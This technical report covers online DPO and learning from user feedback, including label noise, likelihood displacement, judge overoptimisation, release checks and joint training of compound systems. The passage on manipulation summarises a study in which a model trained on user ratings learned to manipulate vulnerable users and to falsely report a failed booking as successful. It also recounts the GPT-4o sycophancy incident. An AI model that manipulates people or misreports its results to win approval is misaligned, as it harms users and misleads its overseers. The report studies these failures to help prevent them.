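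With the same number of comparisons, MPG-DPO scored 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than plain online DPO on length-corrected AlpacaEval across three 7-billion-parameter models, and 1.0 to 1.4 points higher on Arena-Hard. These differences are several times the variation between three training runs. On AlpacaEval, the advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues removed either the filter or the rule for choosing the pair.

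Language models supplied all of these labels. The simulated user was Kimi-K3, working from a fixed template. Tests of personalisation used three other models, each of which labelled the training pairs and then scored the result. Real users are less consistent and may change their minds. The method rejects a new choice when every known preference strongly conflicts with it, which guards against mistakes but could also discard a real change in taste.

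### Why feedback can be both noisy and informative

Praise was a poor guide to response quality in the logs that Liu and colleagues studied. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because people thanked the model for answering requests it should have refused. In the logs from LMSYS, a site where visitors test chatbots, some users praised the model to coax it into harmful tasks. A developer who rewards whatever users praise would train the model to comply with harmful requests.

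To study complaints, the researchers then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the disappointing answers, using either the request alone or both the request and the complaint. They fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models on the rewrites. Each table cell gives the score without the complaint, then with it.

| Model and logs | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 / 6.68 | 28.7 / 24.5 |
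| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 / 5.86 | 49.0 / 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 / 6.86 | 28.0 / 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 / 6.32 | 51.7 / 31.8 |

The complaint mostly helped on the 80 short questions of MT-Bench and hurt in every case on WildBench. One proposed explanation is that WildBench requests are long and precise, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow precise instructions less closely.

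Don-Yehiya and colleagues challenged the idea that such feedback is of little use. They planted errors in good answers, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing safety condition, and generated feedback describing each error. They also collected 1,000 real complaints. Two models revised each answer with and without the feedback, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether the error was gone. In a separate test, they gave the same judge only the request and the two revisions, and it picked the better revision. The last column covers cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem.

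| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the only fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped both models fix more errors, but the judge often failed to prefer the corrected answer. The judge could declare a tie, so preferring the corrected answer 34% of the time doesn't mean it chose the wrong one in all the other cases. The figures are more reliable for planted errors than for real complaints. Human annotators agreed well with the judge about which planted errors were fixed (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only weakly about real complaints (0.24).

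These findings are consistent because the studies measured different things. A complaint can help repair the answer it refers to, even though training on thousands of such repairs makes a model worse on other people's requests. Some of the apparent harm may also come from the evaluation, since the language model that scored WildBench may have overlooked some of the same improvements. Such oversights alone are unlikely to explain Mistral's twenty-point deficit.

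This makes it difficult to filter preference pairs for DPO. Jin and colleagues needed a reward model to make their pairs usable, but an automatic judge is most likely to miss a correction when it relies on the user's knowledge of something that models lack information about. A developer could have people check a sample of the rejected pairs, especially those in which the user named a specific error.

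### Random mistakes and shared biases

Suppose users truly prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, but 20% of the labels are flipped at random by slips and misread messages. The preferred answer then appears to win

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

of the comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% preference corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, and a 74% preference to a gap of $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$. DPO learns a gap less than half as large as the true one, but the order of the two answers doesn't change.

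Randomly flipping labels preserves the order of preferences if the flip rate is below one half and there are enough labels. With 20% of labels flipped, telling a slight majority from an even split takes about 2.8 times as many labels as it would without flips. Unanimous preferences would appear as 80%, a log-odds gap of 1.39, so noise shrinks strong preferences the most and makes the trained policy more cautious.

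A bias that many users share can reverse the preference that DPO learns. Suppose 30% of users always choose a flattering answer over an honest one, while the rest judge the answers on their merits and choose the honest one 70% of the time. The honest answer then wins only $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$ of comparisons. DPO learns that flattery is slightly better, and more labels only reinforce this conclusion. If the developer also replaces the reference model after every round, that slight preference can grow into a strong tendency to flatter, as in the earlier calculation about drift. rDPO's correction for random flips can't help, because these users choose flattery consistently.

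### Manipulation and flattery

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with repeated rounds of KTO on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking assistance. The model learned harmful ways to get good ratings, including encouraging destructive behaviour and claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them and treated the others normally, so an average over all users would hardly show the problem. Using a language model to filter the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

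These users were programs designed to reward the behaviour, so we can't infer from the experiment how often it would arise with real people. A milder version reached real people on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively agreeable. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its account from May 2025, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, to which the update had added one based on thumbs up and down from ChatGPT users. OpenAI judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

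Neither case used DPO, but the arithmetic of the biased majority still applies to DPO because it depends only on the labels. One safeguard is to add to the protected set described earlier, where users can't outvote them, pairs in which the honest answer is preferred to the flattering one.

### Logs and live systems

Companies train models on what their users do, but the published examples use methods other than online DPO. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used logs from Jingyan, a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 6,303 sessions that ended in a purchase, rewarding it for ranking the purchased item near the top. They then used follow-up messages, giving a copy of the model the user's next message and training the model to match the copy's token probabilities without that message.

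On held-out sessions, the model ranked the purchased item first 42% of the time, up from 27%. The share of answers that DeepSeek-V3.2 judged to have resolved the user's concern rose from about 55% to 60%. GRPO accounted for nearly all of the ranking gain. But we can't tell from the logs whether shoppers would buy more or be happier with the new model, because they could only buy items the old assistant had found. Zhang and colleagues also treat a final message with no reply and no purchase as feedback. One of their examples counts it as a complete rejection, although the shopper may have been interrupted.

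*Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025) describes a live system in the code editor Cursor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In Cursor's example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so the model should show nothing when $p$ is below 25%. Cursor reports that a model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28% more often.

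Cursor used a policy-gradient method instead of DPO because each programmer sees one suggestion, which gives a score but not the pair that DPO needs. Policy-gradient methods are a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the policy using scores on its own outputs. They need data from the current model, so Cursor had to deploy each new version before it could collect data for the next step. Each cycle took one and a half to two hours.

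| Work | Source of feedback | Training method | Updates from live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Logs of ChatGPT users | DPO in rounds | No |
| Jin and colleagues | Logs of ChatGPT users | Offline and online DPO | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (MPG-DPO) | A language model | Online DPO | Simulated |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | KTO in rounds | Simulated |
| Zhang and colleagues (shopping) | Logs of shoppers | GRPO, then distillation | No |
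| OpenAI, GPT-4o | ChatGPT users | Reinforcement learning | One release, withdrawn |
| Cursor | Programmers | Policy gradient | Several times a day |

None of these projects repeatedly updates a model by DPO on feedback from that model's own users. Jin and colleagues predict that such a loop would bring major gains over their fixed data. DPO's tolerance of older samples might mean that a developer doesn't need a cycle as short as Cursor's two hours, though the evidence for this tolerance comes from automatic judges.

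Training on logs also misses how an update changes who supplies the next labels. In the flattery example, the honest answer wins most comparisons as long as fewer than about 29% of users always choose flattery. If the share starts at 20%, the honest answer wins 56% of comparisons. If a live update then made the model slightly more flattering for some other reason, those users might return more often and others might leave, until the share passed 29% and later updates began to reward flattery. The share never changes in a fixed log, so a developer would see this only by tracking who gives feedback after each release.

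## Checking an update before it is deployed

A falling DPO loss shows only that the policy separates the chosen and rejected responses in its training pairs more widely. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees a higher expected reward when the loss falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared many checkpoints and found that the loss hardly predicted how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries. A developer who updates a model every week therefore needs other measurements.

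| Fault | Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses become less probable | Average log-ratio of the chosen responses in a fixed set of pairs, relative to the original model | It falls update after update |
| Probability moves outside the pairs | Summed probability of both responses in each pair, plus a reading of new samples | The sum falls and unfamiliar kinds of answer appear |
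| Responses grow longer | Average length on fixed prompts, and win rate among responses of similar length | The win rate rises only where length does |
| Variety shrinks | Several samples per prompt, compared with one another | More near-duplicates |
| The judge's score rises while quality falls | A second judge, and tasks with known answers | The scores move apart |

### Why a chosen response can lose probability

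Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for training that lowers the loss and also makes the chosen responses less probable on average. This happened to the pair with log-ratios of −1 and −6 in the first worked example, and the gradient shows why. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$ and $\log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$. A small DPO step moves the weights in the direction $g_c - g_r$, so, apart from a common positive factor, the log-probabilities change by

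$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) = \|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r, \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) = g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2$$

The gap between the two log-probabilities grows by $\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen response loses probability whenever $g_c\cdot g_r$ exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$, which can happen when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger. Suppose the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The chosen response's log-probability changes by $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$ and the rejected response's by $1.6 - 4 = -2.4$. The loss falls because the gap grows by 1.8, even though both responses become less probable.

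Razin and colleagues derived a score of the same form that takes less computation. It replaces each gradient with the sum of the response's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers from which the network predicts each next token. The score is $H_c\cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$, where $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums for the chosen and rejected responses, and a high value predicts displacement. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in score, and models trained on higher-scoring groups always lost more probability on the chosen responses. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict how much probability they lost.

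Training can shift probability from the preferred answer to answers with the opposite meaning. In one test, researchers trained OLMo-1B on one prompt at a time to answer "No" rather than "Never". Averaged over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, while "Yes" became much more likely. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" can remove the negative meaning the two words share, and the remaining vector may point towards "Yes".

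The same thing happened with safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and treated refusals as better than compliance. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant only to teach the model to refuse, but it lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding a likelihood term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less. Pairs of two refusals alone were enough to cause the problem, as were pairs of two compliant answers, so a developer can avoid much of it by keeping only pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer.

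### Whether fresh pairs help

The model generated the refusal pairs before training began, so the experiment was offline DPO on the model's own pairs. Sampling throughout training could reduce or increase displacement. Two samples from one policy tend to be similar, and this similarity causes displacement. When Razin and colleagues used pairs written by a range of other models and labelled by people, the chosen responses became more probable and refusals did not fall.

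Fresh sampling also lets the judge correct the policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues describe a case with three possible responses, A, B and C. One label prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and no pair contains C. The DPO loss is as low when the policy writes only C as when it divides its answers equally between A and B. Training on these fixed pairs can never correct a policy that writes only C, but in an online run the judge will soon compare C with other responses. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) makes a similar theoretical argument for on-policy sampling.

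Fresh pairs therefore probably repair displacement more than they prevent it, and they can repair it only when the bad response is common enough to appear in the samples. This is a prediction, because the displacement experiments described here all used fixed pairs.

Fresh pairs also make displacement harder to detect. Over the policy's own samples, the average log-ratio is the KL divergence, so it never falls below zero. A developer who averages log-ratios over each new batch will see nothing wrong even if the answers the judge preferred last month have become improbable. Detecting this requires rescoring a fixed set of old pairs after every update.

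The average log-ratio of the chosen responses can fall on the fixed set without harm. If these responses resemble the original model's text, the average is about $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, so it falls as the policy moves away from that model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that summaries improved at first while the chosen responses lost probability, and got worse only later. The log-ratio is therefore most useful as a signal to read new samples and see which kinds of responses gained probability.

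### Losses that resist displacement

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows why DPO tends to work mainly by lowering the probability of the rejected response. Suppose the chosen response has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Doubling the chosen response's probability widens the log-ratio gap by 0.69, but takes 0.4 of the total probability from other responses. Halving the rejected response's probability widens the gap by the same amount and shifts only 0.05 to other responses.

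The paper that proposes Bounded DPO (BDPO) trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. With DPO, the chosen and rejected responses both became less probable, so probability moved to responses outside the pairs. BDPO replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, lowering the rejected response's probability can widen the gap between the two responses in the loss by at most $\log 2$, or 0.69. After that, only raising the chosen response's probability reduces the loss. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, BDPO scored 74.3 and DPO 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter model. Each result comes from one run on fixed pairs.

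Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss fits two objectives, one that penalises movement on all responses and one that penalises it only on responses in the pairs. In the best solution to the second objective, the probability of every response in a pair falls to at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its original value if some response outside the pairs has at least as high a reward.

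Their loss, SquaredPO, uses a different measure of distance that satisfies a condition they prove necessary for avoiding this fall. If $t$ is a response's probability divided by its original probability, DPO's margin contains $\beta\log t$ and SquaredPO's contains $(\beta/t)\log t$, so SquaredPO's effective $\beta$ for a response doubles when that response's probability halves.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over fixed TL;DR pairs. Among the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first pass, the probability kept falling in every later pass for 99.63% with DPO and 4.21% with SquaredPO. With a smaller Qwen model on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57% and 1.64%, so DPO doesn't always make the decline continue for nearly all of these responses. The table gives the Llama models' win rates against their starting model, as judged by GPT-4.

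| Passes over the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline but barely improved on the starting model. Both methods used $\beta = 0.01$, which constrains SquaredPO far more. If a rejected response's probability falls to a hundredth of its original value, the drop adds 0.046 to DPO's margin and 4.6 to SquaredPO's, so that pair soon stops affecting SquaredPO's updates. DPO with a larger $\beta$ might also have avoided some of the damage. Online DPO normally uses each pair once, so the results after four passes are weak evidence of how it would perform.

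### When the judge's score rises and quality falls

A policy overoptimises a judge when the score it trains against keeps improving while its answers get worse. Offline DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on fixed TL;DR pairs, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of $\beta$. As the KL divergence from the reference grew, the win rate rose and then fell. The runs with the weakest constraint peaked after a quarter of the data, and the smallest model declined soonest.

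They fitted the win rate with a formula from earlier work on reward models:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. A developer who has evaluated several checkpoints can fit $a$ and $b$ and estimate the best distance, but the estimate applies only to that model, judge and data. A follow-up in June 2025, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, scored summaries with a separate reward model as a proxy for true quality. Its modified loss kept the policy much closer to the reference and avoided the decline even with a small $\beta$.

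Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with online pairs in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to be harmless, using judges of different quality. When the judge was DeBERTa, an older and weaker model, the trained models often won over 90% of comparisons with their starting models, but their average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks could fall by more than ten points. The paper describes the judge of these comparisons as a separate model in one place and as the training judge in another, but the drop in benchmark accuracy doesn't depend on which it was.

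Fresh pairs therefore did not prevent the fault. Results also varied widely between repeated runs, so each run needs checking even if an earlier one went well. With DeBERTa, Gemma-2B's accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points (standard deviation 14.1), because some runs collapsed and others didn't.

Recent reinforcement-learning experiments show the same fault with other losses. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training score for medical answers rose to 72%, while a separate quality score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), GRPO training on legal questions turned 141 right answers out of 320 into wrong ones and corrected only four. Accuracy had already dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, when the logged KL divergence was only about 0.007, so a KL limit would probably not have stopped that run.

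Training against a flawed judge doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every true score, which makes its scores wrong but leaves its rankings perfect. Quality can also decline from the start, so a developer can't rely on an early improvement as a safety margin.

### Length and variety

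Length is one of the easiest features for a policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues regressed the log-ratios of sampled responses on their lengths and found that length explained more of the variation in weaker models. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not stop overoptimisation. A developer should therefore track length and compare quality among responses of similar length, as Guo and colleagues did in the original online experiments.

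A policy's answers can become less varied while each one still looks good, so a judge that scores one answer at a time can't detect the change. Suppose a policy answers a request for a story with four kinds of plot, each a quarter of the time. Two samples then have the same kind of plot 25% of the time. If one kind grows to 85% and the others shrink to 5% each, two samples have the same kind of plot 73% of the time.

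Chen and colleagues prove, under limited conditions, that drawing DPO pairs unevenly from the possible responses makes the trained policy more concentrated, while more even sampling keeps it varied. Online DPO draws its pairs from the policy itself, so a loss of variety in one update could make the next update's pairs more uneven. A simple check is to sample ten responses to each of a hundred open-ended prompts, always at the same temperature, and measure how similar the responses to each prompt are.

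### A release procedure

The developer should write down the limits before seeing any results, then run the same checks on every candidate.

1. **Fixed prompts.** Keep about 1,000 prompts that never enter training, and generate answers with the candidate, the deployed version and a fixed early version. Add some recent prompts each time, since users' requests change. Keep another set for occasional use, because choosing among many candidates on the same prompts gradually fits the model to them.
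2. **A separate judge.** Compare the answers with a judge that played no part in training, in both orders. A different name isn't enough, since two reward models trained on the same labels can share the same errors. People should check a sample, especially where the two judges disagree.
3. **Distance and old pairs.** Run the earlier check for drift, the KL divergence from the original model, and score the fixed pairs for displacement.
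4. **Length and variety.** Compare both with the fixed early version as well as with last week's model.
5. **Older behaviour.** Run tests with known answers, including refusals, coding, factual questions and the protected preferences.
6. **A limited release.** Give the candidate to a small share of users, and keep the previous version ready to replace it.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, shows why the tests of older behaviour need separate scores and a stated tolerance. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B eight times with a form of DPO on fixed pairs about financial filings, then tested three tasks with 160 questions each. A task passed only if the 90% interval for its change in accuracy lay within five points of zero. Accuracy at extracting fields from documents changed by −0.55 points, and the task passed. Accuracy at writing tool calls changed by −3.52 points, but the task failed because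 the interval extended outside the allowed range. Accuracy at sorting requests into five categories fell by 30 points. The training pairs covered neither extraction nor sorting, so a developer could not easily have predicted that sorting would get much worse while extraction barely changed.

The scoring program can also raise a false alarm. Partway through Yuan's training, extraction accuracy appeared to be 61.6%, but it was 98.8% once the program treated "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer.

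### How small losses pass

Suppose a candidate wins 52% of 1,000 comparisons with the deployed model. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48 / 1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 49% to 55%, so the candidate may be slightly better or slightly worse. The calculation assumes 1,000 different prompts. Ten comparisons on each of 100 prompts provide less information, because answers to the same prompt tend to win or lose together.

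Suppose every update is slightly worse than the version before it, with a true win rate of 49% against that version. If the developer blocks an update only when its whole interval lies below 50%, each update has about a 90% chance of passing. In the Bradley-Terry model, each update lowers the reward by 0.04, and these losses add up.

| Updates released | True win rate against the previous version | True win rate against the fixed early version | Chance that 1,000 comparisons with the early version reveal a loss |
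|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 10% |
| 3 | 49% | 47% | 49% |
| 5 | 49% | 45% | 89% |
| 10 | 49% | 40% | Over 99.9% |

A single check would need about 20,000 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a 49% win rate. Comparing each candidate with a fixed early version takes only 1,000 comparisons and reveals the loss within a few updates. It also covers a case missing from the table, where preferences form cycles and every version can beat its predecessor but still lose to the early one.

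Comparing the model with an early version can miss a decline after a period of improvement. If the model once won 60% of these comparisons and now wins 56%, it still looks better than the early version. The developer should plot this win rate over time and, after a drop, compare the candidate directly with the best past version.

A stricter rule is to require evidence that any loss is small. The developer could release a candidate only if the lower end of the interval for its win rate against the early version is above 48%. The candidate would then need to win about 51.1% of 1,000 comparisons, or about 49.6% of 4,000.

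For tests with right and wrong answers, the developer should compare the current and updated models question by question. If the updated model gets 30 of 1,000 questions wrong that the current model got right, and 20 right that the current model got wrong, accuracy falls by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Testing the models on separate sets of 1,000 questions, at around 80% accuracy, would give a standard error of 1.8 points.

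### When to roll back

Some failures, such as a clear fall in refusals of dangerous requests, should block or reverse an update at once. Others need to be rechecked because they may be due to chance. With twenty independent tests, each with a 2.5% chance of wrongly reporting a loss, an update that changes nothing has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. The developer can repeat the failed test on new prompts and roll back the update if the loss appears again.

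When a faulty update is rolled back and training continues from a stream, the trainer has to return to the last accepted checkpoint as well, including the reference model and optimiser state saved with it. Otherwise the next candidate will have the same fault. Feedback collected while the faulty version was live also needs checking before it is used for training, particularly if that version had learned to flatter its users. Its rejected answers may be useful examples of the fault, but training on its chosen answers could reintroduce it.

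## Writing one preference loss for several components

In many AI products, one model's output is another model's input. A language model may write captions for an image generator, or a planner may break a task into steps for an executor. Users see only the final picture or answer, so their preferences show which result was better but not which component was responsible.

*Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 was asked for three pictures of a cat getting progressively angrier and wrote captions for the image generator DALL·E. In one attempt, each caption described an angrier cat than the last and each picture matched its caption, but the three pictures showed no clear progression. A judge who looked at one caption or one picture at a time would have found little wrong.

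Their method, SysDPO, trains all the components on preferences between final results. Plain DPO can't do this directly, because it needs the probability of the final result given the user's request. That probability depends on every caption or plan the system might have written along the way.

### Adding up the log-ratios

To write the loss, a developer first draws the system as a directed graph, with one node for the request and one for each output. An arrow runs from each node to every output that depends on it, and the graph can't contain loops. The probability of everything the system writes in one run is then a product with one factor per output. For a planner $\pi_p$ that writes a plan $y$, and an executor $\pi_e$ that reads the request and the plan and writes an answer $z$,

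$$p(y, z \mid x) = \pi_p(y \mid x)\;\pi_e(z \mid x, y)$$

SysDPO uses the whole run, plan and answer together, as the response in the DPO loss. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. If $(y_c, z_c)$ is the run with the better answer and $(y_r, z_r)$ the run with the worse one, the margin is $m = \beta\,(d_p + d_e)$, where

$$d_p = \log\frac{\pi_p(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_p^{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_p(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_p^{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}, \qquad d_e = \log\frac{\pi_e(z_c \mid x, y_c)}{\pi_e^{\mathrm{ref}}(z_c \mid x, y_c)} - \log\frac{\pi_e(z_r \mid x, y_r)}{\pi_e^{\mathrm{ref}}(z_r \mid x, y_r)}$$

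Each component has its own reference model, and a larger system adds one such term per output. The loss is still $-\log\sigma(m)$, and each component's gradient has the same form as in ordinary DPO. No gradient has to pass through the text between the components. The components affect each other's training only through the shared weight $\sigma(-m)$.

The formula for the optimal policy also shows how an ideal system would divide the credit. The following result comes from applying that formula to the whole run, not from the SysDPO paper. Let $Z(x,y) = \sum_z \pi_e^{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x,y)\,e^{r(x,z)/\beta}$, which is large when the reference executor tends to do well with plan $y$. At the optimum, the log-ratios are

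$$\text{planner: } \log Z(x,y) - \log Z(x), \qquad \text{executor: } \frac{r(x,z)}{\beta} - \log Z(x,y)$$

The planner gets credit for plans that the executor can use, and the executor gets credit for doing better than usual with the plan it received. The $\log Z(x,y)$ terms cancel in the sum, so the margin depends only on the reward, as in ordinary DPO. They would not cancel if the executor were trained alone on these pairs, because its two answers respond to different plans.

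Wang and colleagues prove that, under strong conditions, SysDPO gives final answers the right relative probabilities. The data must include every combination of plan and answer, the components must be able to represent the solution, and the reference must give every run the same probability. With such a reference, $Z(x,y)$ is the same for every plan, so the ideal planner writes every possible text equally often, including gibberish. The ideal executor's answer depends only on the request, not on the plan. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether training produces useful plans.

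### Plans that nobody recorded

The simpler version, SysDPO-Direct, requires a dataset that contains the intermediate outputs. Most public preference datasets have only a prompt and two final responses. For these, SysDPO-Sampling estimates the probability of a final response by adding up a few possible plans:

$$p(z \mid x) \approx \sum_{\alpha}\pi_p(y_\alpha \mid x)\;\pi_e(z \mid x, y_\alpha)$$

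The planner generates the plans $y_\alpha$ with diverse beam search, which looks for probable texts and penalises those that are similar to each other. The loss uses this estimate for both responses, under the current system and the reference models.

Since both responses use the same plans, this version can identify which plan helped. Suppose plans A and B are equally probable. With plan A, the executor gives the chosen response a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −105. With plan B, it gives both −103. Plan A then accounts for 95% of the chosen response's estimated probability but 12% of the rejected one's, so the update makes plan A more likely and plan B less likely.

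Both versions are offline DPO in this report's terms, because neither generates new preference pairs during training. SysDPO-Direct trains on a fixed set of complete runs. SysDPO-Sampling draws new plans after every update, but the final responses and their labels never change, and the system being trained may not have written those responses.

### What joint training achieved

Wang and colleagues tested SysDPO-Direct on requests for three images with a steadily changing attribute, such as brightness. Llama-3-8B wrote the captions. A program scored each image for the attribute, giving $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and the sequence received

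$$q = a_3 - a_1 - \left|a_2 - \frac{a_1 + a_3}{2}\right|$$

A perfect sequence of 0, 0.5 and 1 scores 1, and the same images in reverse order score −1. The researchers generated four sequences per request and made six pairs from them. Diffusion models, the type of image generator used here, don't give an exact probability for an image, so the loss uses an upper bound based on how much better the model predicts noise added to the image than its reference model does.

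| System | Average $q$ | Images in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.20 | 32% |
| Best of four untrained sequences | 0.16 | 67% |
| Only the image model trained | −0.03 | 38% |
| Only the language model trained | 0.23 | 65% |
| Both trained | 0.25 | 73% |

Most of the improvement came from better captions. The same scoring program labelled the training pairs and evaluated the results, so some of the gain could come from exploiting its errors. The training images came from Stable Diffusion XL, but the image model being trained was the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the pairs were off-policy for that component from the start. This may be one reason it gained so little.

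The other main experiment used SysDPO-Sampling with two separate copies of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, one to draft an answer and the other to improve it. The researchers used public preference pairs, $\beta = 0.5$ and two drafts per prompt. On 193 held-out prompts, GPT-4 Turbo compared the systems' answers with the dataset's chosen responses and with the untrained system's answers.

| Training | Win rate against chosen responses | Win rate against the untrained system |
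|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | – |
| Ordinary DPO on each model separately | 16.6% | 57.3% |
| SysDPO, drafting model only | 16.0% | 60.4% |
| SysDPO, refining model only | 18.1% | 63.9% |
| SysDPO, both models | 19.8% | 66.4% |

With 193 prompts, a win rate of 66.4% has a standard error of 3.4 points. Joint training clearly beat the untrained system, but its lead over training the refining model alone is too small to be conclusive. The same joint method with two drafts scored 68.5% in a separate comparison of sampling methods, which gives some idea of how much these scores vary. Four drafts worked no better than two. A three-model system, in which one model combined drafts from the other two, won 58% of comparisons with its untrained version.

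The joint system also learned more slowly. Its win rate peaked at around step 55, compared with step 40 when only the refining model trained and step 10 when only the drafting model did. All three win rates then declined slightly, which Wang and colleagues suggest was due to overoptimisation.

### One weight for every component

In ordinary DPO, a pair's weight shrinks as the policy learns it. In SysDPO, all components share one weight, which shrinks when any of them learns the pair. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the planner has moved the right way, with a log-ratio of +3 for the chosen plan and −5 for the rejected one, so $d_p = 8$. If the executor has learned nothing, then $d_e = 0$ and the margin is $0.1 \times (8 + 0) = 0.8$, so both components get a weight of $\sigma(-0.8) = 0.31$. The executor would have had a weight of 0.5 if it had been training on its own.

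| $d_p$ | $d_e$ | Shared margin | Shared weight | Executor's weight if trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 20 | −10 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the executor has moved in the wrong direction. Trained alone, it would get a strong correction, but in the shared loss the planner's gain offsets the executor's error and weakens that correction. The effect probably favours the component with the longest outputs, because its log-ratio adds up changes over more tokens and can produce a large margin sooner.

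A developer can partly compensate by giving each component its own coefficient, so that $m = \beta_p d_p + \beta_e d_e$. The derivation still holds if the original objective weights each component's KL penalty by its coefficient. A larger $\beta_p$ keeps the planner closer to its reference, but the developer still can't tell from it which component was responsible for the preferred result.

It helps to log $d_p$ and $d_e$ separately. If the total margin is healthy but the executor term stays at 0, this suggests that the system has stopped training the executor, which may still need training.

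### Good plans that lose

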